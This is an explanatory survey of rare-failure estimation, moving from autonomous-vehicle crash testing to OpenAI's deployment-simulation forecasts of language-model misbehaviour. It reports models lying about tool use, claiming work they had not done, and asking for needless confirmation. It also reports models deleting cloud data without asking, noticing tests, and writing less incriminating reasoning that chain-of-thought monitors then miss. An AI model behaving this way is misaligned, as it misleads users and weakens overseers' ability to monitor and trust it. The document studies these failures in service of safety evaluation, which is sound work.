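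Another check is to average the weights of all the tests, including those without crashes. Xu proves that this average estimates the share of the natural distribution that the proposal covers, so it should be about 1 if nothing is missing. In the pedestrian example, the missing share would be at most five in a million, which is too small for this check to detect because the average of 1,900 weights varies by about 6% from one experiment to the next. The check can also raise a false alarm, because a good proposal may be designed to leave out most harmless driving.

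Xu suggests looking for the missing clusters by starting many searches from random places and checking whether the sampler visits everything they find. In 60 trials, 16 results passed this check, and 15 of those were accurate. The check needs a smooth formula with slopes and curvatures, which a crash test doesn't provide. Xu also proves that no check based on a finite number of queries can rule out missing probability, because two distributions can match at every point tested and differ greatly elsewhere. Similarly, a driving system could always have a fault that none of the tests so far would have triggered.

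### Many hazards, each of them rare

The pedestrian was a single oversight. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a car on real roads may face a huge number of hazards like it. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles and each drive a billion test miles:

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
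|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | once per 100 million miles | once per 100 billion miles |
| What a billion test miles show | every kind, about 10 times each | about 1% of the kinds |
| After the developers fix everything they saw | with luck, no surprises left | one surprise per 1.01 million miles |

This is the heavy-tail argument that hazards individually too rare to appear in testing may together make up most of the risk. Direct counting still works in this case, because both cars have about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, enough to measure the rate to within about 3%. Importance sampling greatly underestimates the rate if the proposal comes from failures that testers have already found. For the second car, a proposal covering every kind of surprise seen in a billion miles would give about 1% of the true rate.

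Whether road hazards follow this pattern is an open question, and Koopman's slide puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Test miles can provide some evidence. In Good–Turing estimation, the share of surprises whose kind has been seen only once approximates the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. That share would be almost zero for the first car and about 99% for the second. The calculation works for ordinary driving but not for crashes found by an optimiser, because their numbers depend on the search. Engineers would also have to agree on when two surprises count as the same kind.

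Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, think the essential problem is the rarity of dangerous events and the many variables they involve, rather than the shape of the tail. Most data therefore contain almost no information about these events. They prove this for neural networks, which learn by averaging a correction over many examples. If only one example in 10^r is dangerous, learning from all the data makes the correction at least 10^r times as variable as learning from the dangerous examples alone. The proof assumes that corrections from harmless examples cancel out on average and that they are typically as large as those from dangerous examples. Liu and Feng expect the second assumption to be roughly true early in training.

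This matters for crash rates because testers increasingly train networks to choose the proposal. As the car gets safer, the network has fewer crashes to learn from. Discarding the harmless moments, as Feng and colleagues did, solves the problem only for dangers the filter detects. A filter that keeps only moments with a nearby vehicle on a collision course would probably discard the moment before a hidden pedestrian steps out.

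The two arguments are compatible. Liu and Feng explain why each hazard is hard to learn about, and Koopman explains why learning about some of them may not be enough. The number of kinds of hazard matters a great deal for a reweighted crash rate, because a single rare hazard stops being a problem once testers know about it.

One reply to the heavy-tail argument is that a system usually has far fewer failure regions than variables, as *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states. That is plausible for a simulator with a fixed list of variables, but most of Koopman's surprises are things that nobody put on the list. A more promising reply is that one ability can deal with many hazards. A car that brakes for any large object doesn't need separate training for sofas and ladders, so 100,000 kinds of surprise needn't mean 100,000 faults. Liu and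 Feng point out that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours, presumably because they generalise in this way.

Developers can also fix problems after near misses, before the same hazard causes a serious crash. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, consider this a possible argument for safety, but note that it must account for hazards that affect many cars at once, such as a power cut that could leave hundreds of robotaxis facing dead traffic lights. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, adds that robotaxi companies already rely on remote staff for situations that the software can't handle. This helps only if the car detects that it needs help, and machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

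In *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) avoid p(x) because the data behind it are hard to collect. They measure the share of possible scenarios that are dangerous, counting each equally, and argue that for very safe cars this gives about the same ranking as crash rates. For other cars, it can rank the more dangerous car as safer. Suppose scenario severity runs from 0 to 40. A car that crashes in every scenario above 14 fails in 65% of the range, while one that crashes only between 5.0 and 5.1 fails in 0.25%. The second car looks 260 times safer but crashes about 770 times as often, because scenarios between 5.0 and 5.1 occur far more often than those above 14.

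### When the simulated car isn't the real car

Even a proposal that covers every failure gives the crash rate of the simulated car. If F(x) is 1 when the real car crashes and F_sim(x) is 1 when the simulated one does, the error is

μ_sim − μ = Σ p(x) · [F_sim(x) − F(x)].

The importance weights don't appear in this formula. They correct how often each situation arises but not errors in its simulated outcome, so with more tests the estimate converges to the wrong crash rate. If the real car's brakes are slightly weaker than the simulated ones, so that it crashes above severity 13 instead of 14, its crash rate is 2.7 times the estimate.

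Crash rates can be even further off when a simple model stands in for the commercial software. Warner and colleagues ran the commercial truck planner and a standard car-following formula with the same kind of random perception errors. The formula's runs ended in a crash 40.1% of the time, and the commercial planner's never did. Several of the crash rates in the earlier driving studies come from cars controlled by similar formulas, so they don't predict how often commercial software would crash.

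Perception is especially hard to simulate. Koopman describes an early vision system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained no rain or construction sites. A simulator that gives the software the exact position of every pedestrian, as in the Autoware.Universe tests, can't reproduce that failure. Warner and colleagues partly account for perception by adding random position errors, but they base the size of those errors on a safety requirement, not on measurements of real sensors. Weighting by the probabilities of those errors would therefore not give a crash rate for the road.

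The other drivers also have to react realistically in the last seconds before a crash. Peng and colleagues find that drivers in real crashes increasingly brake as the collision approaches. In Strive and LD-scene, two programs that generate crashes, the other vehicles mostly kept accelerating and showed little emergency response. Both programs are designed to produce collisions, not crash rates. But a traffic simulator with the same fault would turn some near misses into crashes and could make the tested car look worse than it is.

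### Comparing predictions with road records

The most convincing test would be to predict a fleet's crash rate by reweighting, record the prediction, and compare it with the fleet's later crash rate on the road. None of the studies described so far reports doing this. Most of them tested simulated cars or research vehicles, so there is no fleet to compare with. A company with its own simulator could have made the comparison without publishing it.

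Waymo's record is now long enough to check a prediction of its injury crash rate. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives that rate as about 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres, or 0.68 per million miles, up to June 2026. Over 271 million miles that is about 180 crashes, enough to measure the rate with a relative error of about 7%, so a prediction wrong by a factor of two would be easy to detect. The check would compare Waymo's cars only with a simulation of the same cars, so it wouldn't need the human benchmark, which Koopman (2025) describes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* as hard to determine.

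Waymo's record is still too short to test a predicted rate of severe crashes precisely. Clubic reports that Waymo had 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than expected from human drivers, a 95% reduction, which implies that it had only about three. If a simulation had predicted six, a fleet whose true rate matched that prediction would still have three or fewer about 15% of the time, so a count of three wouldn't be enough to reject the prediction.

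The total also combines many versions of the software. Koopman warns that any update or change in the surroundings may make earlier experience irrelevant. At Waymo's recent pace, a version used for four weeks would cover about 15 million miles and have about ten injury crashes, so a crash rate estimated from that version alone would have a relative error of about 30%.

A fair test would also have to match the conditions. Auto.cz notes that Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, that it hardly ever snows where the cars operate, and that the figures can't fully account for the time of day. The road record also reflects help from human staff who assist the cars remotely, so a simulation of the software alone would predict something different.

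The prediction and the record must also cover the same events. Federal rules require Waymo to report any contact with a vehicle, person or object, and Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) gives a total of 797 such crashes in six months. Many are trivial, and according to *Data*, the impact changed the speed by less than one mile per hour in 40% of Waymo's collisions in Phoenix. If a simulator counts every overlap between two vehicles as a crash, its results must be compared with a count that includes these minor contacts, not with the injury figures.

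A record of crashes on the road can also miss hazards. *Data* reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although federal records showed no Waymo crashes related to freeway construction in Phoenix.

The mix of crashes may be a better test than the total, because it can reveal a failure region that the simulation missed. In the pedestrian example, about six out of seven real crashes would involve a pedestrian, while the simulation would have predicted hardly any, so the testers would probably discover their mistake from the first crash on the road.

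## Language-model usage logs as an exposure model

None of the driving studies compares a predicted crash rate with a fleet's later record, but OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made that kind of comparison for language models. It forecast how often new models would misbehave, released them, and measured how often they did. The forecasts came from logs of ordinary conversations, which take the place of recorded traffic. The other parts of a driving test have counterparts too:

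| Driving test | Language-model test |
|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | Logged conversation prefixes |
| The car under test | The candidate model, which the developer may release |
| The driving simulator | Simulated tools, such as a stand-in for web search |
| Crash detection | A grader |
| A mile or a cut-in | One turn of a conversation |

A conversation prefix is a logged conversation up to and including a user's message. The candidate model writes a new reply to the prefix. A grader, which is another model or a classifier, then classifies the reply as a failure or not.

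Logs are in one way easier to use than traffic recordings: a tester who wants only the next reply doesn't need a model of how other people react. The prefix already contains everything the user typed, so the tester can use it unchanged. Testing later replies does require such a model, because nobody knows what the user would have typed after the new reply.

Language-model failures are harder to detect than crashes. A driving simulator only has to check whether two vehicles overlap, but deciding whether a reply deceives the user takes judgement, and graders get some cases wrong.

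### How deployment simulation works

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described a method called deployment simulation. A candidate model answers prefixes sampled from an earlier model's logs, and its failures serve as a forecast of its failure rates after release. Williams, Raymond and Carroll had published a forerunner in December 2025, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. The 2026 version has five steps:

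1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, giving each the same chance. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour and count the share of replies that it flags. That share is the forecast.
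5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

In the notation for driving, x is now a prefix and p(x) is how often it arises in real use. F(x) is the elicitation probability, the probability that a fixed prompt produces the behaviour when the model's answer is sampled at random. The failure rate per turn is still μ = Σ p(x) · F(x), and the forecast is simply

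μ̂ = (number of flagged replies)/n.

This calculation uses no importance weights, because the prefixes already occur in their natural proportions. Deployment simulation is therefore direct counting, done before release instead of after it.

It also has the same precision as direct counting, with a relative error of about 1/√(nμ). The logs for GPT-5.2, one of the models in the study, contained about 200,000 conversations. A behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 turns would appear about 20 times in that many prefixes, for a relative error of 22%. A behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 turns would appear about once, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives that frequency as the lowest these experiments could be expected to measure. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and correct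 for the distortion, but they didn't do so in this study.

Counting these failures is practical because many of them are far more common than car crashes. In 259 of every 100,000 turns, or about one in 390, the graders found GPT-5.4 claiming to have done work that it hadn't done.

The candidate model writes only one reply in each simulation, and the earlier replies in the prefix come from the old model. This is like starting a new car's test from a position the old car had reached. The simulation might therefore miss a fault that builds up over several of the candidate's own replies. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

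### The conversations and the behaviours

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The study forecast each later model's behaviour from the logs of the model before it, which gave three forecasts.

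Identifying details were stripped out automatically, and the researchers left out a good deal of OpenAI's traffic:

- conversations of users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats
- conversations of OpenAI's own employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- the API, through which other companies' software uses the models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
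- conversations with file attachments

The rates describe only the traffic that remains, so a company that builds its own product on the API can't assume they apply to its customers. People with something to hide may also be more likely to choose a Temporary Chat or refuse to share their data, which would make the rates for some kinds of misuse too low.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate, sexual content or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involve deceiving the user, for instance by inventing search results. One of them is calculator hacking, in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies, with separate instructions for each behaviour. For misaligned behaviour such as deception, the researchers also gave it the candidate model's private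 reasoning (its chain of thought).

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI reports results on these prompts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The other predicts that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one.

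### Predicting whether a behaviour becomes more common

Challenging Prompts exist for nine of the harmful-content behaviours, which gives 27 changes to predict over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of the 13, and the Challenging Prompts did so for 7.

Three of the prompts' six misses were on extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change each time, while the measured rate rose, fell and rose again. The first two changes are based on very few cases, because a rate of 2 per 100,000 means only about four cases in 200,000 conversations. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the prompts score 7 out of 10.

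OpenAI concentrates on large changes because they matter most when deciding whether to release a model, but a developer can't know beforehand which changes will be large. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times, neither much better than chance. Across all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the prompts 16.

The forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports the 12 out of 13 (92%) as a result for GPT-5.4, but only four of the 13 changes concern that model. The simulation predicted all four correctly, and the prompts predicted two. The other nine changes come from forecasts that the researchers reconstructed for models already in use.

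### Predicting the rate itself

Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for three models), the correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7.

These figures are less informative than they seem, because some behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets the common and rare ones roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the assumption that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

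Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how uneven the results were:

| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 turns) | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
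| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from GPT-5.2's rates. It predicted that fabricated facts and calculator hacking would become much rarer, but both became more common.

To compare the methods formally, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the outcome. If the forecast is p and the behaviour occurs in a share r of real turns, the score is

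−[r · log p + (1 − r) · log(1 − p)],

and lower is better. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse than that of the no-change forecast. If the two were equally good, chance alone would give the simulation a result at least this favourable about two times in three (p = 0.66). The study therefore provides no evidence that the simulation beats the no-change forecast overall.

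That average depends heavily on a few behaviours. Excluding fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead, and excluding lying about tools would have put it much further behind. This test can't show that the simulation is useless either.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and for 3 of the other 9. Part of that difference follows from how they divided the behaviours, because the no-change forecast is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less than 1.5 in the second.

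The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, which sampling noise can't explain. At the measured rate of 35.2 per 100,000, about 200,000 simulated replies would contain about 70 cases, but at the forecast rate they would contain only three or four.

### Blinded, but revised after release

The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. They first looked at the real rates a day later, so the final forecasts were blind, but OpenAI couldn't have used them to decide whether to release GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the blinding but leaves out the revision.

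Once they had seen the real rates, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing against. Correcting them made the simulation look worse:

| Version | Chance result at least this good, against no change | The same, against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, revised but blind | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcome | 0.66 | 0.047 |

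The last figure is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, but Williams and colleagues say it shouldn't count as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the data. Neither comparison was statistically significant with the forecasts made before release.

The researchers also checked for new kinds of misbehaviour. The only one they know of in ChatGPT traffic during these releases is calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. Their audit found this behaviour when they later ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1, so it would have given a warning before release. An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. They conclude that no new misbehaviour occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 turns, because a behaviour that common should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations. This assumes that the audit never misses anything that appears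 at least ten times, and calculator hacking is the only real case they had to test that assumption.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently from the old one, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real product. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate the two errors by running another simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own logs. Any difference beyond chance between the rates in this simulation and GPT-5.4's real rates comes from the simulated environment. The difference between the rates in this simulation and the original forecast comes from the change in prefixes.

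Suppose the forecast rate for some behaviour was 20 per 100,000, the rate measured on GPT-5.4's own prefixes was 30, and the real rate was 15. The old prefixes made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.5, and the unrealistic environment made it too high by a factor of 2. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too high by a factor of about 1.33.

The environment caused more of the largest errors than the change in prefixes did. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product, a problem they say they have since fixed.

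This is like testing with a simulated car that brakes differently from the real one. Better engineering can reduce the error, but more prefixes won't. The error from using old prefixes was small for successive models released a few months apart, but the researchers warn against assuming that it would stay small if a new model let people do very different things.

### Simulating the tools

Many replies involve tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network hundreds of times in one task. The log contains only the results of the old model's requests, and the candidate may make different ones. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, such as deleted data.

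Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. This model could look up the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of past requests and responses. It also had read-only access to some network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4-based judge a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. When the tool simulator had no extra information, the judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. When it had all the extra information, the share was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They had tuned the simulator's instructions over eight rounds while also strengthening the judge, so a new judge might be better at telling the sessions apart. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports 42% for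 a newer model, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge.

A simulation can fool a judge and still give the wrong failure rates. A more direct check is to simulate a model already in use and compare its simulated rate of misbehaviour with the rate recorded in real use. OpenAI says that for GPT-5.4 in Codex, the rates agreed "just about, within error bars".

### Whether the model notices the test

Unlike drivers in a simulator, a language model may behave better if it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were real or part of an evaluation. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of those in each group of traditional tests.

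They also looked for conversations in which the model reasoned about how people would grade or monitor it. This happened in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of simulated ones, and 0.84% to 76% of those in traditional tests. A commenter on the forum version of the paper suggests that tool errors and other surprises often prompt such reasoning, and that real conversations contain more of these surprises.

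These results are good evidence that ordinary chat prefixes don't look like tests to GPT-5.2. Simulated sessions matched the originals less closely for a later model doing coding tasks with simulated tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of simulated Codex tasks. The figure was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models.

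### When the grader is wrong

A grader makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some failures, and it raises false alarms on some harmless replies. If it catches a share s of the failures and flags a share f of the harmless replies, the measured rate is

s · μ + f · (1 − μ).

For rare failures, the second term can be much larger than the first. Suppose that a model gives dangerous advice in one turn per million, and that the grader catches every case but also flags one harmless reply in 10,000. A million turns would then produce one true flag and about 100 false ones, so the measured rate would be about 101 per million instead of 1. If a new model gave dangerous advice twice as often, the measured rate would rise only to about 102.

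Subtracting the false alarms works only if the tester knows their rate, f, very precisely, because a relative error of 1% in f would be as large as the true failure rate. Measuring f that precisely would take about 10,000 false alarms, which would require about 100 million replies already known to be harmless.

It is more practical for people to read the flagged replies, or a sample of them, and multiply the measured rate by the share that are real failures. The graders flagged GPT-5.4 for extremism in 4.6 of every 100,000 turns, which is about 32 of the 700,000 conversations, few enough for someone to read in a day. The measured rate includes false alarms, so the graders' false-alarm rate can't be above 4.6 per 100,000. But without reading the flagged replies, nobody can tell whether most of the flags are false alarms.

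Reading the flags doesn't reveal the failures the grader missed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports tests of the monitor the company uses on coding agents. The monitor rated severity correctly 97.6% of the time on 21 real sessions people had labelled as serious. On 63 borderline sessions, it rated the behaviour as serious 69% of the time. OpenAI then removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a kind nobody had thought of. The monitor still detected 95% of the serious cases, but it rated fewer than half of them as serious.

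Comparing forecast rates with those measured after release won't reveal these grading mistakes, because the same grader produces both. If the grader wrongly flags every reply that quotes a hateful text to translate it, it will do so before and after release, and the two rates can match exactly. The comparison shows how well the simulation predicts the grader's flags, but someone still has to check whether those flags are correct.

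### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts with new models. In April 2026 it called its forecasts for GPT-5.5 experimental and warned of "significant biases". It also suspected that removing personal details from the logs had caused facts to be wrongly flagged as fabricated.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, in July, OpenAI instead simulated both the new model and GPT-5.5 on the same GPT-5.5 prefixes and reported the difference between the two simulations. Dividing one rate by the other cancels any exaggeration that the simulation applies equally to both models. OpenAI predicted that the overall amount of harmful content would stay about the same, that sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and that the new model would misrepresent its work about 30% less often. OpenAI used a lenient threshold for these changes, which about one comparison in ten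 will pass by chance when nothing has changed.

The July system card also reports how closely the simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's real rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise. These figures measure the simulation's realism, not the accuracy of OpenAI's forecasts. OpenAI wrote that it couldn't fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

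The simulation's prediction for coding agents has been partly checked against real use. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI says it saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' use of the model.

In September, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 past Codex tasks from its own staff. The monitor flagged actions of that severity 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, which is 53% fewer. Because the counts are small, the 95% range for this reduction is wide, from about 30% to 70% if the two counts are treated as independent.

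Part of that fall could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in these tasks by reading the model's chain of thought, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there. Astra also showed signs of noticing the test more often. When OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation for the fall, but doesn't rule it out, because a model could suspect a test without writing that down.

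### Public conversations as a substitute

OpenAI made all of these comparisons using its own models, logs and graders. Outside researchers can't repeat them without access to the private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published.

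The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 WildChat prefixes. On average, the resulting rates were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private logs. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

WildChat can expose faults that are absent from its original conversations. In a companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to its real-world rate, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the earlier replies. Across five OpenAI models, predicted and real-world rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real-world rate.

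The predictions were much worse for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. They report errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours, but that number is hard to interpret because they also give an average error of only 3.6 for all misaligned behaviours. The 37 comes from raw ratios, which a few rates close to zero can make enormous. A second measure that allows for sampling noise also showed a significant difference, so WildChat does seem to be a poor guide to these behaviours. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

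Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer doesn't show the model's doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to check the answers for any misbehaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, and the two tests ranked those models almost identically. But agreement between two tests doesn't show that either predicts real failure rates. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may also favour OpenAI's models, although a second OpenAI judge gave nearly the same ranking.

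Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to check WildChat against their own logs. Until those companies do, the error of 2.44 applies only to OpenAI's models. The error may be larger for other companies' models, since every conversation in WildChat began with a user talking to an OpenAI model.

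## What can and cannot be reweighted in language-model testing

OpenAI's deployment simulation selects logged turns uniformly at random and samples one reply to each, so it can't measure failures much rarer than one in 200,000 turns. To measure rarer failures with the same number of replies, a tester has to make failures more common in the sample and then weight the results to correct for this, as driving researchers do.

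Chance enters a turn of conversation twice, once in which prompt arrives and again in which answer the model samples. Let h(x, y) be 1 if answer y to prompt x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure rate is then

μ = Σ p(x) · F(x), with F(x) = Σ P(y | x) · h(x, y).

The first sum runs over prompts and the second over the answers the model might give to a given prompt. A tester can distort either distribution, but needs the natural probabilities to undo the distortion. The model's developer can compute P(y | x) for any answer, but nobody can look up p(x) for an arbitrary prompt.

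### Weighting the answers

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole answer is the product

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The probability of a traffic episode is also a product of factors, but researchers must estimate each one from recordings. A language model supplies the factors itself, so the natural distribution has no fitting error, provided the tester uses the same sampling settings as the real product.

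In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probability of a fixed prompt. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers much more often, sample answers from the copy, and have a grader check them. The copy serves as the proposal distribution, so they weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

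Suppose the original starts to comply with a harmful request once in 10,000 tries, the copy does so half the time, and both continue in the same way from there. Each harmful answer from the copy then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 1/5,000. If 250 of the copy's 500 answers are harmful, the estimated rate for the original is 250 × (1/5,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000.

In practice the two models also differ in later tokens. An answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, of which there can be hundreds, so the weights can become as noisy as those of a long driving episode. Angell and colleagues reduce the noise by using the copy to generate only the first part of an answer. The original generates the rest, so the ratio for each of those tokens is 1. They also blend the two models' probabilities at each step, much like a defensive mixture. They use the cross-entropy method on a tenth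 of the prompts to choose how strongly to alter the copy and when to switch, then use those settings for all prompts.

They tested five openly available models on 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. When the models always chose the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. A test with one answer per request would have understated the risk and missed the difference between the two models.

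Angell and colleagues report that weighted estimates match direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 directly sampled answers have a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

The evidence is weaker at 1 in 10,000 than at higher probabilities, because the direct estimates used for comparison come from 10,000 answers per request. A request with that probability produces an average of one harmful answer in 10,000, so its direct estimate has a relative error of about 100%. The researchers also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. That would exclude about 37% of the requests with a true probability of 1 in 10,000, and the direct estimates for the rest would average 1.6 in 10,000. Estimates far below 1 in 10,000 have no direct check.

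The method also worked for two kinds of failure that don't involve harmful requests: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and making up facts. On 20 leading questions for each, weighted estimates were at least as accurate as direct ones at every sample size. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

Outside testers usually can't use this method, because altering the copy requires access to the model's internal parameters. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They periodically shift sampling towards partial answers that look more likely to end in the rare event, which resembles splitting. They report better efficiency and reliability than direct sampling on safety-related tasks.

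Such methods need a score for how promising each partial answer is, and a good score is hard to find. The ideal score would be the probability that the partial answer ends in failure, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that, before the first token, this probability is the number the tester wants to estimate. Training a model to predict it is also hard, because ordinary sampling yields so few failures to learn from. Testers therefore have to use a rougher score, which makes the estimate noisier but needn't bias it.

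Conversations of several turns need a simulated user as well. Angell and colleagues give a formula for weighting these conversations but haven't tested it. The weight is the product of the ratios for the model's replies. The user's messages add no factor because they come from the same simulator whichever model is replying. The result is a failure rate among simulated users, and it applies to real users only if they would write similar messages.

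### How much the wording matters

Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without changing their meaning or trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1.3 in 10 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful of the 25 rewordings.

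A few dozen samples are enough to check the 28%, but not the 1.3 in 10 million. The смaller figure is an importance-sampling estimate, which could be far too low if the altered copy rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that the original would give. Direct sampling confirms the general pattern. In a test of 100 requests with 100 answers each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. Each of these rewordings was the worst of 25, so a typical one has less effect.

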